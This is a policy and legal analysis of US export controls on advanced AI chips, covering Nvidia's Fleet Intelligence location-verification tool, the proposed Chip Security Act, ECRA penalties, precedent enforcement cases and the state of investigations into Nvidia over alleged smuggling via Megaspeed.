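BIS checks some buyers before it grants a licence and verifies some goods after shipment. It calls both of these end-use checks, as the Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's inspector general, explains. The findings of a 2025 House bill, H.R. 4505, which congress.wiki reproduces, give the numbers. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, and its officers carried out more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024. With 11 officers, that is

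1,400 ÷ 11 ≈ 127 checks each

or about one every two working days, for all controlled goods and not just chips. BIS also processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024.

Larger budgets for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have not necessarily meant more chip inspectors. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. BIS spent the recent increases mainly on controls against Russia and on a new office for the security of communications technology. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) puts planned spending on defence-related activities at $239 million, about twice the 2024 level, and describes end-use checks as a critical element of that work.

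US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can help investigators follow a suspicious delivery, but it can't locate the servers once someone has unpacked them and thrown the crate away.

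Sellers can also inspect, and Nvidia does. The value of a visit depends on what the inspectors check. In the Supermicro case, the smugglers allegedly filled a warehouse with replica servers. An inspector could detect such replicas by switching them on and reading the serial numbers, but not by counting boxes. Inspectors may also fail to get in, as Nvidia's staff did at Megaspeed.

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He and his colleagues compared physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met their standards for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Ping-based checks time a signal between the chip and a trusted server. The researchers then simulated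 more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The result depends on the costs and smuggling rates they assumed, but only very different assumptions would reverse it. They still recommend inspections as a follow-up when a ping-based check finds something odd.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's own software for checking where its chips are after the sale is called Fleet Intelligence. It is free, and Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional service for keeping data centres running well.

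1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols the server with a token from Nvidia. The operator also gives the agent a label for the site, known as a compute zone. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, part of the tool's manual, nobody can now assign this label from Nvidia's side.
2. Within about five minutes the server appears in an online inventory. The agent keeps sending data on its hardware, temperature, power and workload, along with a regular "heartbeat" that shows it is still connected.
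3. Every day, or on demand, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with a certificate stored on the chip. As Nvidia explains in its technical introduction, a remote service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The tool estimates where the GPU is. When Reuters first described the feature, an Nvidia official said it would use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).
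5. The operator can download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. BIS, or anyone else, can check the signature with free software.

The time delay is useful because a signal in an optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal from Kuala Lumpur to a chip in Shenzhen and back needs at least

2 × 2,500 ÷ 200 = 25 milliseconds

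If a chip replies to a server's request within two milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres of that server. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean a bad connection. This works only if the chip itself has to sign the reply, because otherwise a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could reply for a chip that is somewhere else.

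CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but perhaps not Singapore from Johor Bahru, or the approved building from a nearby warehouse.

### What the software cannot see

The agent can report only while the server is on and connected. The table shows what Nvidia would probably learn in five situations.

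| What has happened | What Nvidia can see |
|---|---|
| The server is running at the declared site | Its identity, estimated location, workload and latest heartbeat |
| Someone has switched it off or cut it off from the network | When it went offline, but not where it is now |
| It is still in its crate and nobody has enrolled it | Nothing, unless Nvidia compares the inventory with its sales records |
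| It is in Shenzhen and connects openly | A new location |
| It is in Malaysia and a company in Shenzhen is renting it | A server in Malaysia |

The operator can also disconnect a server deliberately. Nvidia's *Usage*, another part of the manual, gives a command that removes a server's credentials, after which the server sends Nvidia no more data. The agent also has an offline mode, in which it writes its data to local files. Both have ordinary uses, such as retiring a machine or running one in a closed network.

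A server that stops reporting is a reason to ask questions, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* software keeps some of the evidence. Its release notes describe a "last seen" time for each server. An operator can set the software to remove machines that have been offline for a long time, but they still appear in inventory reports, and the software records their removal.

Nvidia's *Reports* explains that a valid signature on the report proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not prove that the file lists every server, because the operator can filter a report by site, group or date before downloading it. An inspector would need to ask for the whole inventory and compare it with Nvidia's sales records.

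The check that the GPU signs is the hardest part to fake, but when Nvidia made the tool generally available, this check worked only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations. For the H100s and H200s that many neoclouds bought in 2023 and 2024, an inspector depends more heavily on a software agent that the operator installs and controls.

Nvidia can use its Fleet Intelligence software to monitor chips but not to turn them off. When it announced the software, Nvidia said its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. If the software locates a server in Shenzhen, Nvidia can stop supporting that server and tell BIS.

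### Nvidia's measures of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It said it would continue its own inspections after delivery and apply the new rules on rented computing worldwide. It is also creating the post of chief compliance officer, which will report to the chief executive and the board, and is considering external candidates. A new vice president will lead a national security team whose staff have government experience. The team will assess the risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers, as Yildirim reports.

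Nvidia did not say when the software requirement starts, whether it covers chips that neoclouds already own, or what happens to a customer that refuses. The tool covers "over 100,000" GPUs so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly acquired. The term "non-US" is also unclear, since a cloud company in California may have a Chinese parent.

The measures can be read as an admission by Nvidia that its earlier checks were too weak. Nvidia had the software in 2025 but let customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers were unlikely to do so. Huang told the Senate that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics", and that he and the company now see more clearly the methods China might use to get restricted technology. Nvidia would also have less need for a new team to assess customers if it were satisfied with its earlier assessments.

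The other reading is that Nvidia is doing more than the law requires. No rule makes a seller put location software on its customers' servers, and Huang described the measures as part of a problem that no company can solve alone. Companies under investigation often tighten their procedures whether or not they broke any rules, so American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence or culpable conduct. They may accept them as evidence that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

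Both readings are partly right. With these measures, Nvidia has in effect admitted that it could have known more about where its chips were, at least since it developed the software, but not that it had to know more or that anyone ignored a red flag in 2023 or 2024.

Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies servers in Malaysia, said the new government rules add another layer of compliance for honest, properly vetted customers (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he said his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. For those customers, the software could be more useful as evidence in a licence application than as a deterrent to smugglers.

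### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some kind of check compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-sponsored it in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Within a year of the act becoming law, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

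The definition includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and Commerce would choose among them. Periodic on-site audits could be enough, so the act might not lead to electronic tracking. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, rightly notes that the word "periodic" does not require surprise visits, so an operator that knows when the auditors are coming could borrow servers before they arrive.

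Cotton's original bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If such a duty had applied in October 2025, Nvidia might have had to tell the government why it was blocking Megaspeed.

The act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Its supporters want to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills, including this one. Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, was still urging the Senate to pass the package in remarks his office released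 on 6 December (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

H.R. 4505 would place at least 20 export control officers at American embassies and consulates for five years. They could look into the cases that the software flags, which 11 officers would struggle to do.

### Objections about feasibility, security and trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private, and remembers their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" (MIT Technology Review, relayed in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nothing is in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review. But Nvidia has since made location software a condition for a whole class of customers, so it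 can hardly argue that the basic idea is infeasible.

Nvidia's security objection is more serious. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and kill switches in chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. China's internet regulator had just summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, so the company had reason to worry about how foreign customers would react. A hospital in Jakarta, for example, might reasonably avoid a chip that the US government could turn off.

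Supporters can reply that a location check needs no such switch, because a ping-based check measures a delay and confirms a signature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says this kind of check protects privacy without enabling government surveillance. That claim is too strong if an American company holds an inventory of its foreign customers' chips, because investigators can demand company records. Nvidia's open-source agent addresses part of the concern by letting customers see what data it collects.

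The Action Fund also argues that better tracking would let BIS approve more exports, since it could rely less on restricting whole countries. This is plausible for Malaysia, where the November 2026 rule affects honest buyers as well as smugglers. But the act would not require BIS to relax its restrictions in return.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little without context, because a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a strong argument against relying on location to enforce the rules on rented computing, but a weak one against using it to find smuggled servers, where the main question is whether the chip has left the country.

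### How tracking adds to what a seller knows

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia enrols 400 servers in Fleet Intelligence, all of them stop reporting in the same week, and a month later the company orders 400 more. The tracking data gives Nvidia a red flag about what would otherwise look like a satisfied customer's repeat order. If Nvidia ships the second order without asking what happened to the first 400 servers, investigators could infer knowledge from its conscious disregard of the data.

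What Nvidia knows is less clear if the data sits in a database that nobody in compliance reads. Its lawyers could argue that a company is not aware of a fact merely because its computers have recorded it. But ignoring the data could count as self-blinding, and because Nvidia has announced that this software is meant to combat smuggling, it would have trouble explaining why its compliance team never looked.

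The tool also gives Nvidia more direct information about end users, because a neocloud that bought its servers from Supermicro will now report to Nvidia itself. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence to cloud tenants too, so if a Chinese developer signs up to monitor its rented chips, Nvidia may learn who is using them. That information could matter for the new licence requirement on rented computing.

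A seller that tracks its chips voluntarily takes on a legal risk that a competitor can avoid by not tracking. This is one of the better arguments for making tracking compulsory, which would remove that advantage. Tracking can also protect the seller, since a series of records showing the chips at the declared site is good evidence that the seller had no reason to suspect diversion.

To get that protection, Nvidia would need to decide in advance when to investigate servers that go offline. Servers often go offline for repairs or power cuts. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs are offline on an average day, that is 1,000 GPUs, most of which will probably be back within the week. A sensible rule might be to ask about any site where a large share of the servers go offline together, or where they stay offline for more than a month, and to hold new orders until the operator has shown where the servers are.

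## What a violation costs and what a case against Nvidia must prove

If Nvidia shipped chips without a licence it needed, the Commerce Department could fine it up to twice the value of the sale, even if nobody at the company meant to break the law. Prison is possible only if the government proves that the violation was wilful.

### Fines, prison and export bans

ECRA sets the penalties in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*. The maximum civil fine for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $374,474, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data for October 2025, so Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty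 Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts.

The fixed sum matters only for small sales. Twice the value is the higher figure for any sale above

$374,474 ÷ 2 = $187,237

which is the price of about five data-centre GPUs at $35,000 each.

A person or company that wilfully violates the rules commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. That fine is small compared with a large chip order, but a convicted company must also forfeit the gross proceeds of the violation, not just its profit. A separate federal law lets courts raise a criminal fine to twice what the defendant gained.

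Commerce can also ban a violator from exporting anything under the EAR. After a criminal conviction, the ban can last up to ten years and extend to related companies and people. For Nvidia this would be far worse than a fine, because the EAR cover its advanced chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. When BIS imposed such a ban on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. BIS would be very reluctant to ban Nvidia, since that would also hurt the American companies that depend on it. A suspended ban, which takes effect only if the company breaks the terms of a settlement, is much more plausible.

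### The maximum on $1 billion of sales

Suppose BIS proves that a seller made $1 billion of unlicensed sales, in 100 shipments of $10 million each. The figure is hypothetical and is not an estimate of Nvidia's sales to anyone. The maximum civil penalty is

100 × 2 × $10 million = $2 billion

BIS rarely has to impose the maximum. Its penalty guidelines, revised in September 2024, start from a lower figure if the case is not "egregious" or if the company reported the violation itself. The table applies the guidelines to the same $1 billion.

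| | Company disclosed the violation | Company did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $500 million | Up to $1 billion |
| Egregious | Up to $1 billion | Up to $2 billion |

BIS then adjusts the starting figure for the facts of the case. To decide whether a case is egregious, it looks mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, whether managers knew, and how much the violation harmed the purpose of the controls. BIS would treat exports of advanced chips to China as seriously harmful, so most of the argument would be about what Nvidia's staff knew.

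Nvidia could easily pay even the largest of these sums. It earned about $73 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so $2 billion was roughly ten days' profit.

### Time limits, disclosure and compliance programmes

The government generally has five years from a violation to begin a civil or criminal case. Congress doubled the limit for sanctions cases in 2024, but not for cases under ECRA. Each sale has its own deadline, so the government has until November 2028 to begin a case over a sale on 17 November 2023, when the headquarters test took effect, and until June 2030 for a sale in June 2025. A company can agree to extend the deadline, and some do so to keep settlement talks going.

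A company that reports its own violation can get a much smaller fine, but BIS gives this credit only if the company reports before the government has learned substantially the same facts and begun an inquiry. Commerce opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, so Nvidia is probably too late for full credit on anything that inquiry already covers. Nvidia might still get full credit if its board's investigation finds a problem with a customer nobody has looked at. Otherwise, it might get some credit for cooperating.

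Most exporters are not required to have a compliance programme. ECRA calls for Commerce to publish "best practices" for companies that want one. Under its guidelines, BIS considers whether a company had a programme suited to its risks, whether staff followed it, and whether it caught the violation. Having a due-diligence team could therefore reduce a fine for Nvidia, but it would not cancel a violation.

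### Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials

In April 2023, the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese technology company Huawei. Huawei was on the Entity List, and in August 2020 BIS had extended its controls to more foreign-made goods sold to Huawei. Seagate's two main competitors stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate continued and shipped more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, over the following year. BIS charged 429 violations, and the penalty was about 27% of the value of the sales. Seagate said it had believed the sales were legal, but BIS did not have to disprove this because the charges did not depend on what Seagate believed.

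Cadence, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy. It had supplied China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2015. The university ordered under an alias, Central South CAD Center. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew this and hid it from the company's export compliance staff. One sales manager told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's name only in Chinese characters. Cadence paid a little over $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties. It had not disclosed the violations voluntarily, and the Justice Department gave it only partial credit for cooperation.

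The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the facts of the most recent of the three cases in its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. Applied Materials is a California company that makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. In September 2020 BIS sent it an "is informed" letter about SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. Applied Materials was already planning to move part of its production to South Korea, and the day after the letter a manager at its implanter subsidiary told staff "to go into hyper drive" on the plan. SMIC went on the Entity List that December. The company partly built the machines in Massachusetts, finished and tested them in South Korea, and sent them to SMIC without a licence.

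The company's trade-compliance group thought this was legal because the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods. That test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. The system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever a machine passed their checklist for substantial transformation.

BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the rules but still charged it with 56 violations, including two attempts. The penalty was $252,500,300, exactly twice the $126,250,150 value of the goods. The company admitted the conduct and agreed to two audits and a suspended three-year export ban. BIS announced in *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) that the employees and executives responsible have left the company. The earliest charge concerned November 2020, more than five years before the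 February 2026 settlement, so the company had probably agreed to extend the time limit for bringing charges.

Seagate and Applied Materials each knew who its customer was and that the customer was on the Entity List. Nvidia, by contrast, says that Megaspeed was not on the list and that it never received a letter about the company. The Applied Materials case would be more relevant if Nvidia knew that a buyer's parent was Chinese but thought, after the confusion of May 2025, that the headquarters test no longer applied. In that case, Nvidia would have a better excuse than Applied Materials did, because BIS had helped create the confusion.

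Of the three cases, Cadence's is the closest to what critics suspect at Nvidia, because the customer concealed its identity and Cadence's compliance staff did not know who it was. But other Cadence employees did know, and nothing public shows that anyone at Nvidia knew of a hidden Chinese owner behind Megaspeed. If Megaspeed deceived everyone at Nvidia, none of the three cases is a good precedent for punishing Nvidia.

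### Three possible cases

The government could charge Nvidia with making an unlicensed export, with dealing in chips despite knowing of a violation, or with a crime. The table shows what each case requires.

| | Unlicensed export | Dealing with knowledge of a violation | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Nvidia exported chips that needed a licence, without one | Nvidia sold or serviced chips in connection with a past, imminent or intended violation | A violation, or a conspiracy or attempt to commit one |
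| State of mind | None, unless the licence requirement itself depends on knowledge | Awareness of a high probability of the violation | Wilfulness |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Who decides | Commerce, after a chance for a hearing | Commerce, after a chance for a hearing | A jury, unless the defendant pleads guilty |

To prove an unlicensed export, BIS would start with Nvidia's direct sales to Megaspeed after 17 November 2023. Invoices and export filings should show which sales made Nvidia the exporter. BIS would then have to prove that Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, but not that any chip left Malaysia. Where the parent had its headquarters depends on who was behind the shell company that reportedly owned Megaspeed.

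BIS would probably also need to show that Nvidia knew about the parent, except perhaps for sales from January to June 2025. Nvidia would defeat the case by proving that the parent was in Singapore or that a server maker was the exporter. For sales before 2025, convincing ownership documents from Megaspeed would probably also be enough.

The knowledge-based case requires that someone committed a violation, such as an unlicensed shipment from Malaysia to Shenzhen. If the serial numbers of GPUs found in China matched Megaspeed's purchases, that would be good evidence of such a violation. If Megaspeed only rented computing power to Chinese companies, there may have been no violation for Nvidia to know about.

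BIS would also have to show what Nvidia knew when it sold or serviced the chips. A message from Megaspeed to an Nvidia salesman about delivery to Shenzhen would almost settle the matter. Without one, BIS would have to rely on unresolved red flags, such as a note that Megaspeed lacked the power for an order Nvidia then shipped. The refusal to let Nvidia's staff open crates in October 2025 can't prove what they knew in June. Nvidia's best evidence would be records made before each sale showing that its staff asked about the red flags and received credible answers.

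In a criminal case, prosecutors would also have to prove wilfulness. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that a defendant must generally know that the conduct is unlawful, but need not know which law it breaks. Courts have applied similar reasoning to exports. An executive who knew that chips were going to China but thought it was legal would have a defence to a criminal charge, though not necessarily to a civil one. If he had given instructions to use a false customer name, delete messages or hide a sale from the compliance team, that would suggest he knew it was illegal. If Nvidia's lawyers had honestly advised that a sale was lawful, wilfulness would be hard to prove.

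### Whose knowledge counts

A company is generally liable for a crime that an employee of any rank commits as part of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. An Nvidia salesman who knowingly helped a Chinese company buy through a front could make Nvidia liable even if he hid it from Huang and Teter, as employees in China did at Cadence. His deception would help Nvidia argue for a lighter penalty. Nvidia would have a stronger defense if the salesman had acted only for a bribe from the buyer and against Nvidia's interests.

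Courts disagree about whether prosecutors can add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do this in a case about unreported cash withdrawals. Another appeals court was much more sceptical in 2010, in a fraud case against the contractor SAIC. So BIS or prosecutors could not be sure of winning on combined knowledge if one Nvidia employee knew who owned Megaspeed, another knew where its servers were going, and neither told the other.

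A salesman's knowledge can make Nvidia guilty, but to convict Huang personally, prosecutors would have to prove what he himself knew and intended. They would look for messages in which Alice Huang told him where chips were going, or in which he told staff to stop asking about Megaspeed or to give it priority over other customers. His reported acceptance of the block on Megaspeed helps him only a little, because it concerns October 2025 and not the earlier sales.

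According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia faces potential criminal exposure over export controls* (2026), former federal prosecutor Christina Clark said that if Huang acted to keep Nvidia from examining Megaspeed more closely, this could amount to aiding and abetting. A conspiracy charge would be harder to prove. Huang's position could expose Nvidia too. Clark was explaining what prosecutors might look for and did not say that Huang had done any of it. She also noted that prosecutors can use search warrants to get material that Nvidia's own investigators may be unable to reach, such as the contents of a phone.

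False statements are a separate risk. ECRA forbids misleading any US agency in an export investigation, and other laws forbid lying to Congress. Huang and Teter gave conflicting sworn accounts of when Huang learned about the block on Megaspeed. The conflict alone proves very little, because an honest mistake about a date is not a crime.

### Where the investigations stand

Neither Nvidia nor Huang faces charges, and the Justice Department is treating the company as a witness. The department served Nvidia with subpoenas in the weeks before 2 December, but sources told ABC News that the company was not the subject of the investigation (*Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026). Most witnesses do not become suspects, though they can if new evidence turns up.

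On 3 December, a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman of Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated this on television on 6 December. He said the department was looking at Nvidia "not because of potential crimes they've committed, but because of who they are", and because of the companies it deals with (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). He added that anyone at Nvidia found to have committed a crime would face charges (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*).

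This is more cautious than President Trump's claim that the department had "exonerated" Huang, and more cautious than Blanche's own position on 24 November. Gooding's *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’* reports that Blanche nodded at a press conference that day when asked whether he had assured Trump that Huang would not be indicted, though a nod is not a binding promise.

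The department had not formally investigated Huang before his reinstatement. Blanche relied on its investigations of Megaspeed and Supermicro, which had found no evidence that Huang knowingly sent restricted technology to China, according to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). That finding is evidence in his favour, because Nvidia had provided documents and interviews. But investigators looking into what Megaspeed did with its servers may not have examined everything Nvidia's staff knew about the buyer. Reuters also reports that the FBI gave Nvidia's leaders at least two briefings on Chinese espionage tactics. It is unclear whether any briefing named Megaspeed or Alice Huang, but if one did, its date could matter a great deal.

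Commerce has paused its own Megaspeed inquiry at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The title of Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026) stresses that the pause followed Teter's contact with the investigators. A company's lawyer may lawfully call investigators, though, provided he doesn't lie to them or try to obstruct their work.

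Ma reports that Nvidia's board is still investigating whether Huang's relationship with Alice Huang led to any violation of US law, and that the company has delayed its quarterly filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission in the meantime. The delay doesn't mean the board has found a violation, but it does suggest that the company and its advisers don't think Blanche's assurance settles the matter.

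House and Senate committees are also investigating the export sales. The senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees have opened a separate inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, wants subpoenas for Nvidia's board members. Congress can publish documents and refer evidence to prosecutors, but it cannot fine Nvidia under ECRA or convict anyone.

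### Why no charges does not mean no liability

Blanche was talking about crimes. Commerce decides separately whether to impose civil penalties, and it needs less proof. In the Applied Materials case, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action, according to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce, yet BIS imposed the largest civil penalty the law allowed.

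Blanche also described Nvidia as complying with the law, in the sense of having a compliance programme. Applied Materials had one too, and had applied for more than 1,100 licences. Commerce's silence so far is weak evidence either way. The department still has time to begin a case and may be waiting for Justice to finish with Megaspeed, or it may decide that there is nothing to charge.

The two House chairmen accused Huang of "willful blindness" after his interview, but their accusation doesn't establish liability either. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court said that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

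Huang's many answers of "I don't know" don't show that he suspected diversion in 2024 and took steps to avoid confirming it. A chief executive who leaves customer checks to his general counsel may be careless or busy. To prove the chairmen's accusation, the government would need evidence that, at a particular moment, Huang or someone whose knowledge counts as Nvidia's suspected diversion and chose not to look. BIS could argue that "conscious disregard" in the EAR's definition of knowledge is somewhat broader than the Court's test, but it would still have to show which facts the person knew and disregarded.
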